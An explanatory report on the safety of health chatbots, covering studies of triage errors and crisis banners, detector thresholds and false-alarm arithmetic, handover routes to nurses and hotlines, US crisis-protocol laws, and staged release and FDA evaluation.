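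Remarks from friends and relatives, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", changed the advice in cases with two acceptable levels of urgency. The advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a remark and in 8 of 240 without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (plausible range 3.7 to 36.6) from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases, while the raw counts give about 4.5. The effect is less alarming than it looks from the odds ratio, because only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within what the doctors considered acceptable. The remarks had no significant effect on cases with one correct level. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect either, but the numbers were too small to rule out a difference that matters.

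Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined the banner that links users to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. They wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again in two versions, and the banner appeared in only four of these 14 cases. One patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared all 16 times when he described only his symptoms, and never when he added normal blood results. It appeared in one of the six cases in which the patient had a method in mind, and more reliably for a patient who had not thought of one. Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", since a specific method usually means more immediate danger. Fourteen cases are too few to establish a general rule, but normal blood results should not stop a crisis banner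 from appearing.

### How much the answer format mattered

The test's standard prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) changed this format and gave the same 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

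On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might, the models under-triaged 50% of the time if they could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter. All the free-text answers counted as under-triage advised care within a day or two, and mostly the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The AI judges scored this as the 24–48 hour category. About 60% of all free-text answers similarly depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

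Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had a doctor check some of the scoring. The doctor did not agree that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health itself had under-triaged only one of the four cases when they were presented without remarks or other variations.

The reanalysis is good evidence that the 52% figure does not measure how often chatbots miss emergencies in ordinary use. It does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the team could not test the product itself and relied on one doctor for the audit. Conditional advice can also fail a real patient, such as one too confused to check his ketones. The reanalysis does not cover the crisis banner, although the exam-like prompt may have affected that too.

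### Newer models

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight developers on 112 psychiatric cases. Two other 2026 papers compared the consumer versions of newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues) used questions about breathing problems, asked in July, and *Large language models for late-life depression* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues) covered depression in people aged 65 and over. The table shows how often each chatbot advised less urgent care for cases that needed immediate help.

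| Subject | Chatbot | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric emergencies | 15 chatbots together | 23 of 415 (5.5%) |
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| | Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| Depression in later life | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 5 of 30 (16.7%) |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |
| | Doubao (Seed2.0 Pro) | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |

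The figures are not directly comparable because the cases differed in difficulty. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave each chatbot a complete account, typically more than 500 words long, and definitions of the urgency levels. Few people in a crisis write such full accounts. Older people often express suicidal risk indirectly, for instance by putting their affairs in order or calling themselves a burden, which may help explain the poor results on later-life depression.

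In the psychiatric test, 763 of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers were too urgent. The chatbots correctly placed only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. In the emergencies they missed, they often noticed severe deterioration but advised care within 24 to 48 hours because the patient had no active suicidal intent. Asking the chatbots how sure they were would not have helped to catch the misses, since they rated their confidence as high in all 23. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which also paid for the clinicians' ratings.

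Users can also get different advice from the same model when they repeat a question. The respiratory team asked every question twice, in separate conversations. The two answers would have led to the same action for 94% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89% with Gemini and 85% with Grok.

Newer models are also not always safer. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* covers 22 versions of ChatGPT, each tested ten times on 45 cases, two of which were emergencies. Every version except GPT-5 recognised both emergencies every time. GPT-5 recognised them in 18 of 20 attempts without extended reasoning and 17 of 20 with it. Two emergencies are a small sample, but the result is another reason to retest after each update.

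### When people have to describe their own symptoms

All these tests used prepared messages. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) also tested members of the public in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave each of 1,298 people one of ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they chose. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people who used their own sources.

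Those three models are now old. The comparisons above show how newer models respond to a complete description, but not whether an anxious person would give one or follow the advice. A chatbot can partly make up for this by asking questions.

Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, tested whether newer models ask for more information when they need it. The researchers revealed the facts of each case in up to three stages and scored the action that 11 models recommended at each stage. Even when told to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the replies where that was the right next step. Most often they recommended care too soon. In one example, a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 replied with self-care advice, a long list of emergency signs and several possible causes, and asked its questions at the very end,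 which a dizzy person might not reach. GPT-5.5 also helped to write the cases and scored the answers, so its errors may have affected the results.

There is little evidence from actual clinics. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies up to November 2025 and found four. All four tools used fixed rules or decision trees, so the results don't apply directly to language models. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and sensitivity from 62.6% to 100%, but the 100% comes from only ten emergencies. The studies also defined "safe" triage differently. The study with the most under-triage had the highest rate of "safe" triage, 97.6%, because it counted some under-triage as safe. No study measured harm to patients directly, and none compared accuracy between groups such as men and women.

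### How many flags are right

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose a chatbot has 50,000 users a month, of whom 100 are at acute risk, and its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The detector flags 90 of the 100 people at risk and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the other 49,900 users, or 499 people. Of the 589 flags, 90 are correct, or about 15%, a share called the positive predictive value.

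If the specificity falls to 95%, the detector still finds the same 90 people but wrongly flags 2,495 others, so only 3.5% of its 2,585 flags are correct.

A much larger share of the same detector's flags can therefore be right in one service than in another. Stamatis and colleagues audited Ash with an AI judge, which flagged 11 conversations in a random sample and was right about six (55%). About one in 100 conversations in that sample involved suicide or self-harm. If the judge were equally accurate but only one user in 500 were at risk, about 19% of its flags would be right.

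Operators also need to know whether a specificity figure applies to each user or to each message. The calculation above assumes that the detector classifies each user once a month, but a detector may classify every message. If a user sends 40 messages a month and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The hypothetical chatbot would then wrongly flag about 16,500 people. In practice the number would be lower, because the same people repeat the same phrases and the errors would cluster. Even so, a nurse's workload can be very different depending on whether the 99% applies to users or to messages.

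### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors give each message or conversation a score, and the operator chooses the threshold score at which the software acts. With a lower threshold, the software finds more people at risk but also flags more people who are not at risk. The table shows three invented settings for the diabetes chatbot.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | At risk and found | At risk and missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
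|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 99.9% | 70 | 30 | 50 | 58% |
| Middle | 90% | 99% | 90 | 10 | 499 | 15% |
| Low | 98% | 95% | 98 | 2 | 2,495 | 3.8% |

The thresholds are best compared by how many extra false alarms each produces for every extra person found. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one finds 20 more people and adds 449 false alarms, or about 22 per person. Moving from the middle to the low one finds eight more people and adds 1,996 false alarms, or about 250 per person. That may be acceptable if a flag only shows a line of text with a crisis number, which takes a user who is not in danger a few seconds to read, but not if a nurse telephones everyone the software flags or the health system sends an ambulance.

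The health system can therefore use two thresholds. If a message crosses the lower one, the chatbot asks directly whether the user is safe. It alerts a person only if the answer or the original message crosses the higher one. Suppose this second check confirms 95% of the flagged users who are at risk and wrongly confirms 2% of those who are not. It would pass on 93 people at risk and 50 who are not, so 65% of the alerts would be correct. This is a best case, because people may deny being in danger and both checks may fail on the same vague message. Medical device rules may also apply to a chatbot that asks such questions.

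Changing the model can shift the threshold for urgency without anyone deciding to. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots ranked cases by urgency in a similar order but drew the lines between levels in different places. Adjusting each chatbot's labels made it more accurate and did not make it miss more emergencies, at least on reworded versions of the same cases. *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports a similar pattern among three AI judges that checked 3,000 items for crises. They agreed on 93%, but Claude flagged 16.2%, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. On those items, replacing Claude with GPT-5 would cut the number of flags by about a third.

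The threshold for sending a conversation to clinicians often depends on how many they can review. In September 2025 the Ash team ran its AI judge four times on each conversation. Clinicians reviewed any conversation that the judge flagged at least once and a separate classifier did not flag. That produced more false alarms than the clinicians could handle, so in December the team required three flags out of four. There was some evidence that this was safe, because clinicians had reviewed 318 of the September conversations with only one or two flags and found none in which Ash had left a user at risk without crisis resources. Before raising its threshold, any operator should have clinicians check conversations that would no longer be flagged for review.

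### Looking for misses

Reviewing flagged conversations reveals false alarms but not missed cases, so the operator also has to review conversations the detector didn't flag. Before release, clinicians can write test cases in which they know the user is in danger. If the detector catches all of 30 cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10% (three divided by 30). If it catches all of 300, the limit falls to about 1%.

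Based on published failures, the test cases should include a relative who plays the symptoms down, a normal blood test pasted into a message about suicide, slang, a private code, and danger that becomes clear only at the twelfth message. Testers should change one detail at a time, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did, and run each case several times. Some cases should come from people who have been through such a crisis. The set should also cover every language that users write in, whereas Verily's test messages were all in English.

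Reading a random sample of conversations after release works badly as a check when danger is rare. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 random conversations with the chatbot Ash without knowing what the software had decided. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. The team concluded that Ash fails to do so in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved such risk, so a 0.5% failure rate would mean missing about half of them. The team's estimate of the AI judge's sensitivity, also based on these six cases, ranges from 54% to 100%.

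One in 2,000 of the invented chatbot's conversations reveals acute risk, so a random sample of 600 would most likely contain no such conversations, and reviewers would have to read about 60,000 to find 30. They will find more misses by reading conversations that scored just below the threshold and those where two detectors disagreed, which is how the Ash team found the 80 conversations its classifier had missed.

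Targeted reading still can't find a case that no detector suspected. The hypothetical health system is better placed than a consumer company to find these cases, because it runs hospitals. With patients' permission, it could look up everyone who came to its emergency departments with very low blood sugar, ketoacidosis or self-harm, and check whether they had used the chatbot in the previous 48 hours and what it had told them. One of the four studies in the review by Alamoudi and colleagues used a similar check on a COVID-19 tool, which had missed two of 16 patients who went to an emergency department. If 20 of the health system's patients had used the chatbot and it had flagged 14, its sensitivity for such cases would be roughly 70%, whatever earlier tests had shown. The count would still miss people who went to another hospital or never reached one. If the health system deletes conversations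 after 30 days, it would have to run this check every month.

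## Handing the user over to a person

Even a correct and timely alert may achieve nothing if nobody then speaks to the user. Suppose a woman writes to the invented diabetes chatbot at 11 p.m. on a Friday that she has stopped taking her metformin and is planning to kill herself. The health system could show her a telephone number, or a nurse could ring her within five minutes. Escalation means recognising that a user needs a person and then connecting them, and the handover is the second part. In a cold handover, the user gets contact details and has to do the rest herself, while in a warm handover the operator connects her directly.

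### Six routes

The table ranks six routes by how much happens if the user does nothing more.

| Route | What the operator must know | What the other person learns | Who replies, and how fast | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline number | The user's country and language | Only what the user tells them | A counsellor, once the user calls | The user never calls, or the number is for another country |
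| One-tap call | The same, and whether the device can make calls | Usually the caller's number | A counsellor, after any queue | The user hangs up while waiting |
| Live transfer | A number for ringing back | A summary and the latest messages | A nurse on duty, within minutes | Nobody is on duty at night, or the connection drops |
| Message to the user's own clinician | Name, record and clinic | A summary and recent readings | Clinic staff, in hours or days | The message sits unread over a weekend |
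| Contact the user named in advance | The contact's number, and what the user lets the operator share | That the user may need help now | A friend or relative, at no predictable speed | The contact is asleep, or is the cause of the distress |
| Emergency services | The user's exact location | The location and the danger | An ambulance or the police, depending on the area | They go to an old address, or there was no emergency |

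A more reliable way to hand a user over to a person isn't always faster. A message to the clinic arrives even if the user closes the app, but the clinic may not open it until Monday. A hotline could answer within a minute of the user's call.

General chatbots mostly rely on the first two routes. Grohol (2026) points out in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* that these systems cannot contact emergency services, check whether somebody has followed a safety plan or take legal responsibility for their advice. An operator that wants a stronger route has to build the connection and find people to respond. It may also face stricter regulation, because an automatic alert to a clinician would probably put the chatbot in a higher medical device class in the EU.

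A chatbot should ask which country the user is in before it gives a crisis number. The US crisis line, 988, doesn't work in the Netherlands, where the suicide prevention line is 113, and a phone set to American English may belong to somebody living in Amsterdam.

Before a live transfer, the chatbot should ask the user's permission, for example, "I can connect you to a nurse now. She'll see your last few messages. Is that all right?" The nurse needs the user's exact words, the time they were sent, and the chatbot's replies, so that she doesn't repeat a suggestion that has just failed, such as a breathing exercise.

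A message to a clinician provides the most background but can be falsely reassuring. If the chatbot writes "I've let your clinic know" on a Friday night, the user may reasonably expect a call. The chatbot should say when someone will read the message and what to do until then.

Naming a contact in advance lets the user decide whom to involve while she is calm. The health system should ask the contact beforehand whether they are willing, and check with the user every few months that she still wants this person. The message can be as short as "Ana asked us to contact you if we were worried about her. Please ring her now," which reveals neither her diabetes nor her conversations with the chatbot.

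Every handover route needs a time limit and a next step. If no nurse picks up a transfer within two minutes, the chatbot could show the hotline and the emergency number. The health system should test these routes at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, including from a phone abroad. For low blood sugar, the prepared first-aid text should still come before any phone number.

### How many nurses

Suppose a nurse spends 15 minutes on each flag, reading the conversation, ringing the user and writing a note. With the middle threshold from the previous section, the invented chatbot produces 589 flags a month, which would take about 147 hours, or roughly one full-time nurse. With the low threshold it produces 2,585 flags, which would take about 646 hours, or roughly four full-time nurses.

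However, users also get into danger at night and at weekends. Even at the middle threshold, keeping one nurse on duty at all times takes about 730 hours a month, the work of four or five full-time nurses. That nurse would be busy about a fifth of the time, and if flags arrived at random, each flagged user would wait about two minutes on average. At the low threshold she would be busy nearly 90% of the time, and the average wait would be almost an hour, because flags come in clusters and she would rarely have time to catch up. The health system would find eight more people at risk, but all 98 would face that wait. A second nurse on duty would cut the wait to a few minutes and double the cost.

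At an assumed $60 an hour, keeping one nurse on duty around the clock costs $43,800 a month, or about 88 cents per user. In the invented decision log, the health system refused a night nurse because of the cost. If a nurse worked only 40 hours a week and flags arrived evenly, about three-quarters would come when she was off duty, including about 69 of the 90 flags from people truly at risk.

The chatbot could save staff time by asking flagged users whether they are safe before alerting anyone. In the best case worked out earlier, this produced 143 alerts a month, or about 36 hours of work. An existing nurse telephone line could probably handle that, since it is about five alerts a day.

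### What the clinician receives

Sometimes the user makes the handover herself by bringing a chatbot's advice to an appointment. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu) proposes a three-layer process for clinicians whose patients do this.

The first layer identifies the source of the advice: which model produced it, the data it used and their dates, and which statements are measurements rather than inferences. If a patient's chatbot indicates that his blood pressure control has worsened, the clinician needs to know whether the readings came from a proper home monitor or were estimates from a watch. Without that information, she should treat the output as a patient report and check it herself.

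In the second layer, staff sort the chatbot's advice by risk. Lifestyle tips need only an ordinary conversation. Advice on medicines, diagnosis or monitoring goes to a clinician, who records the chatbot's claim, the reason for accepting, changing or rejecting it, any patient preference that affected the decision, and the agreed plan. Signs of acute danger, such as suicidal thoughts or heart symptoms, immediately trigger the clinic's existing emergency procedures. In Xie and colleagues' template, patients upload a dated screenshot, staff tick a risk level, and urgent cases get a call the same day.

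The third layer divides responsibility. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient with chronic kidney disease to take anti-inflammatory painkillers often, which could damage his kidneys further. Once his clinician knows about the advice, she has to check his kidney function, explain the risk and offer something safer, but she isn't responsible for the model's reasoning. Xie and colleagues think ignoring a clearly dangerous claim could increase her legal risk.

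Xie and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual and unvalidated. The second layer is the most useful now because clinics can adopt it on their own, whereas the first depends on companies disclosing how their products work. Xie and colleagues accept that such disclosure may remain limited for some time. They also worry that patients with polished AI summaries will get more attention than sicker patients without them, and want clinics to prioritize by medical need.

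The invented health system runs both the chatbot and the clinic, so it can provide the first layer automatically. A good handover note would separate facts from guesses, as in this example: "23:04, user wrote that she plans to end her life tonight. Stopped metformin, date unknown. Last glucose reading two days ago, typed by hand. Chatbot gave the crisis line at 23:05; no reply since." A summary such as "user expresses low mood" would leave out the words that make the case urgent.

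### Laws that require a crisis protocol

Several US states now require some kind of handover, but for adults the legal minimum is usually the weakest route in the table. New York's law for AI companions requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer the user to 988 or a similar service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). It has applied since 5 November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). Only the attorney general can enforce it (Manatt, *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*). The law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm, and gives no standard for "reasonable" beyond the referral itself (Mondaq, *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*).

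California's equivalent, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), also requires a referral to a hotline or crisis text line. Operators must publish details of their protocol, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. This might include a diabetes chatbot that asks users every week how they are coping, so the invented health system should plan to comply.

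From 1 July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. This number will be hard to interpret. If all the invented chatbot's flags concerned suicide, the health system would report about 7,000 referrals a year at the middle threshold and about 31,000 at the low one, though the chatbot would find only eight more people a month at the low one. The law doesn't require operators to count how many users called.

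Both states have since passed stricter laws for minors. California's is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives them a choice. From July 2027, an operator that determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this risks serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so, or it can give the child a direct connection to 988 or an equivalent line. The exception for serious harm is sensible but hard to apply, because the operator may know nothing about the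 family except what the child has typed.

According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, the governor signed the state's youth chatbot law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The law bans 12 kinds of chatbot feature for minors but adds no crisis protocol of its own, leaving the companion law in force. Its text, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), forbids chatbots to encourage minors to keep secrets or avoid professional help.

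It also forbids the use of health or personal information that a minor gave more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. This protects privacy but could delay a handover or make it less accurate. If a 17-year-old writes on Monday that she has been saving up tablets, and on Wednesday that she is "finally ready", the Wednesday message looks much less alarming without the Monday one. California's law also limits chatbots' memory, but makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe.

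New York's youth law also affects chatbots for adults, because its bans apply unless the operator has used an approved method to check that the user isn't a minor. The law covers almost any generative chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, so the hypothetical health system would need such a check before its chatbot could remember a New York patient's mood from one week to the next.

The crisis duties in these laws all concern suicide and self-harm. They don't require a chatbot to do anything for a user with chest pain, so operators also need to plan for physical emergencies.

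### Whether people use the help

Much of the research on referrals tests ways to answer people's reasons for not calling. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019), an early trial on the mental health app Koko, tested a short automated message meant to increase the use of crisis services among users in crisis. ResourceBot, described in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024), uses fixed if-then rules to encourage people to contact services such as 988 when they need them.

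Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tried the Koko idea on the website of the Dutch helpline 113, in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*. About 3,800 people a month take the site's anonymous test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

The trial randomised 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who had said they were not very likely to make contact. Everyone chose a reason for holding back. Half then read the usual advice, while the others read a message that addressed their own reason, with quotes from a person who had sought help and from two counsellors. At the end, they could click either "exit" or "helpline". Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who read the tailored message chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who read the usual advice,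 a difference that was not statistically significant. The tailored message did slightly raise people's own estimates of how likely they were to make contact later.

Better wording didn't produce more immediate contact. But about a third of a reluctant group clicked a button to the helpline when it was directly in front of them, whereas fewer than a tenth of test-takers normally look for the contact page. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, since people in the trial had volunteered and more than a third dropped out. A click also doesn't prove that a conversation took place, and the helpline's anonymity made this impossible to check. Even so, the result suggests that operators should make it easy to call before they improve the wording.

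The odds of clicking fell by about 12% with each older age group. Nearly half of those who finished were under 25, while the invented health system's patients with type 2 diabetes are mostly much older. The system should therefore expect fewer clicks.

The most common reason for holding back, given by 27%, was that they thought their problems weren't serious enough. A chatbot could answer this in its first sentence, for instance with "You don't have to be certain you're in danger to ring." Another 21% doubted that the helpline could help them.

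People also drop out after the call. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review of 24 studies, includes a study that interviewed people who had called the US national lifeline. Of the callers whom the lifeline referred for mental health care, 44% later used that care. Those with health insurance, or already in treatment, were more likely to do so. If the invented chatbot recognised 90 of the 100 people at acute risk in a month, a third of those 90 called, and 44% of the callers later received care, about 13 people would receive care. The two rates come from very different groups, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that an operator could help more people by improving the handover than by recognising the remaining ten.

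Operators' own figures rarely show whether a handover works, because they tend to count offers of help. The audit of the mental health chatbot Ash, for example, recorded whether it had given crisis resources. To find out whether the handover works, an operator should count how many users accepted, how long they waited and whether they reached a person. A hospital can also check whether they attended an appointment the following week, if they have agreed to this.

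### Fear of being reported

Many people confide in a chatbot because no one is judging them. Grohol cites an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people reported more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress to a computer agent than to a human interviewer, though they knew it was a machine. People can become less open if they expect the operator to alert somebody. In the Dutch trial, 19% of those who finished were scared to talk about their feelings, and 11% were scared that people would find out.

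Referrals can also feel like rejection. If a user has just confided in a chatbot, as in Jeon's workshop, a sudden switch to crisis resources can seem like punishment for honesty. The chatbot can reduce this by explaining why it is offering to connect the user with a person and continuing to talk while the user decides. Legislators may limit its ability to keep talking. The April version of a California bill, *AB 1988* (GovBuddy, 2026), concerned "crisis interruption pauses" for companion chatbots. If a pause ends the conversation before a person has taken over, a distressed user is left alone in the meantime.

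Mueller (2026), in *SOMA*, proposes a framework for preventive health tools in which users set their own goals and limits but can't override the boundary at which symptoms require professional evaluation. He has not tested it. A fixed boundary is easy to defend if it only means that the chatbot keeps recommending a doctor and doesn't offer false reassurance, because the user still decides whether to go. A rule that the operator will contact someone whatever the user wants takes that decision away and needs a much stronger justification.

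### Contacting others without consent

The best argument for contacting someone without the user's consent is that a person in danger may be less able to decide. A man with very low blood sugar may be too confused to consent, and a suicidal crisis may pass if the person survives the night. Doctors and therapists can generally break confidentiality when a life is in immediate danger. A hospital that offers a chatbot to its own patients also has some responsibility for their safety.

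A rough calculation also supports having a nurse phone users at risk. If the chatbot recognises 90 people at risk and only offers a connection, perhaps 30 will accept. If a nurse phoned everyone it flagged, she could reach 45 even if half of the 90 had learned to hide their distress. The two policies would reach equal numbers only if two-thirds hid it, and I know of no good estimate of how many users would.

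This calculation leaves out the people who aren't at risk. At the middle threshold, the nurse would also ring 499 of them each month, or about 6,000 a year. Most would be puzzled, but some would be frightened, and a call to the wrong relative could expose somebody to violence. A police visit can also be dangerous. Contacting a person against her will may do her little good if she denies everything and stops using the chatbot.

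These objections are much stronger against telling relatives or the police than against a phone call from a nurse. If the invented health system explained at sign-up that a nurse may ring, the call would be a modest intrusion. The system should contact relatives or the police only when a clinician has read the conversation and believes the user is in danger within hours, and when attempts to reach the user have failed. Software should never make that decision, because most of its flags are false alarms. The health system should also tell the user what it has done, as California requires when an operator notifies a child's parent.

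### Anonymity

An operator can't send help to someone it can't identify. The Dutch helpline lets callers stay anonymous, which probably encourages some of them to ring. But if a chatbot's operator knows nothing about its users, it has only the first two routes in the table, or a live transfer if the user stays connected. Access codes that the on-call team can match to names in an emergency make the stronger routes possible, though the patient may not be at home that night.

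The hypothetical health system could let patients choose between staying anonymous and using a code. Anonymous patients would get the information, the hotline and a live transfer. Those who use a code would also get calls from a nurse, messages to their clinic and a named contact. Some of the people at greatest risk will choose anonymity, and the health system won't be able to call them unless they decide to give their number during the conversation. But it would probably lose many of them altogether if it didn't allow anonymity. The chatbot should explain the two options before the first message, in words such as "If you stay anonymous, we can give you numbers to call, but we can't send anyone to you."

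## Releasing in stages, checking, and answering for harm

The invented health system now has a chatbot with a written role, a danger detector and a nurse on call. Each part may have passed its own tests, but the health system doesn't know how the parts will work together when 50,000 people use them. It can find out in stages, giving the chatbot more freedom only when the results so far justify it.

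The developers first test the chatbot on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed marking criteria. Next, simulated patients hold whole conversations with it. In silent running, which the FDA calls shadow deployment, the chatbot receives real messages and drafts replies that no patient sees, while nurses answer as usual. In a supervised release, a few real users talk to the chatbot and a clinician checks everything it does. After full release, clinicians check only a sample. The table shows how the hypothetical health system might do this.

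| Step | What the health system does | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Scores answers to 500 written questions | Wrong facts, missing warnings | Trouble caused by vague or partial questions |
| Simulated patients | Runs 300 long conversations, many with a hidden danger | Drift out of role, missed emergencies | Anything nobody thought to script |
| Silent running | Compares drafts with nurses' replies to 1,000 real messages | Replies that a nurse would have corrected | What patients do after reading a reply |
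| Supervised release | Has a nurse read every conversation of 100 users | Confusing wording, misunderstandings | Rare harm |
| Sampling | Reads a weekly sample and every flagged conversation | Decline after an update | Most individual mistakes |

Silent running suits single questions better than long conversations. Once the nurse has replied, the patient responds to the nurse, so the chatbot's next draft is for a conversation that would have gone differently if the chatbot had replied.

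### Assessing a chatbot like a doctor

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which also contains the grid of autonomy and harm, proposes a similar sequence for medical devices that use generative AI. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains the comparison with medical training, in which benchmarking corresponds to a doctor's board exams and "clinical confirmation" to supervised practice. Benchmarking covers clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. Depending on the risk, clinical confirmation could mean running the product on old patient messages, silent running, conversations with actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, or a randomised trial. The manufacturer would test the finished product as users will see it, not only the language model inside. Arnold & Porter adds that independent organisations might keep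 the test questions and mark the answers.

Doctors also face checks after they qualify, and the FDA lists three equivalents. A manufacturer could repeat the benchmark at intervals and compare the score with a preset limit. Clinicians could review a sample of real conversations. Software could monitor for a decline caused by new kinds of users or a changed model. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a product before it goes on sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterward.

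Lenz doubts that this exchange will happen. FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She also notes that the paper leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for its proposals, and thinks the monitoring ideas may need new powers. Her most practical criticism is that the FDA asks for pass marks without discussing how a manufacturer should specify what a product with such varied outputs must do. For example, somebody would have to define "safe advice on low mood" before a pass mark for it could mean much.

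The comparison with doctors is useful but has limits. An exam needs to test only a small part of medicine because a doctor who can adjust insulin will almost certainly recognise low blood sugar. Language models have less even abilities. In the Nature Medicine test, ChatGPT Health recognised every stroke but under-triaged many asthma attacks. A provider can also replace a model overnight after it has passed a test, and the FDA asks for ideas on how manufacturers should detect such changes. For the invented health system, the simplest answer is a contract requiring the provider to keep the tested version available and give notice before withdrawing it.

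### What a benchmark can show

The original HealthBench, from 2025, shows how tests such as OpenAI's HealthBench Professional work. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and a language model checks each new reply against criteria written by 262 doctors. This lets a developer compare two models in hours and notice if an update has made a model worse.

The score is an average, however, so points for a clear and friendly explanation can hide a missing warning. The NOHARM study, first released in December 2025, measured harm directly. It used 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had consulted a specialist. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or stopping a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient. Across 31 models, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the errors. The best models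 still did better on safety than the generalist doctors who took the same test.

A model's safety in NOHARM correlated only moderately with its scores on existing tests of knowledge (about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match). An operator therefore can't assume that the model with the best exam results is the safest. The models in that version are now old, so the 22.2% is weak evidence about today's products. The cases were also referrals written by doctors, whereas a patient who asks the diabetes chatbot about dizziness is unlikely to supply her kidney function and full list of medicines.

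### What a clinical trial adds

Unlike a marking scheme, a trial measures what happens to people. The best-known trial of a generative mental health chatbot tested Therabot, built at Dartmouth College. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by about six points with Therabot and by fewer than three on the waiting list.

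That is a substantial benefit, but comparing Therabot with a waiting list may overstate it, because people can feel better simply from receiving something new. The trial tested Therabot together with staff who read its messages. These staff stepped in 15 times because a participant seemed unsafe and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice. An operator that offered the chatbot without such staff could not claim the same results. Only about half of the 210 participants used Therabot, so the trial could easily have missed a serious harm that affects one user in 100.

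Trials can also show that good test results don't carry over to use by the public. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models did well when tested alone, but members of the public who used them made no better choices than people who used their own sources.

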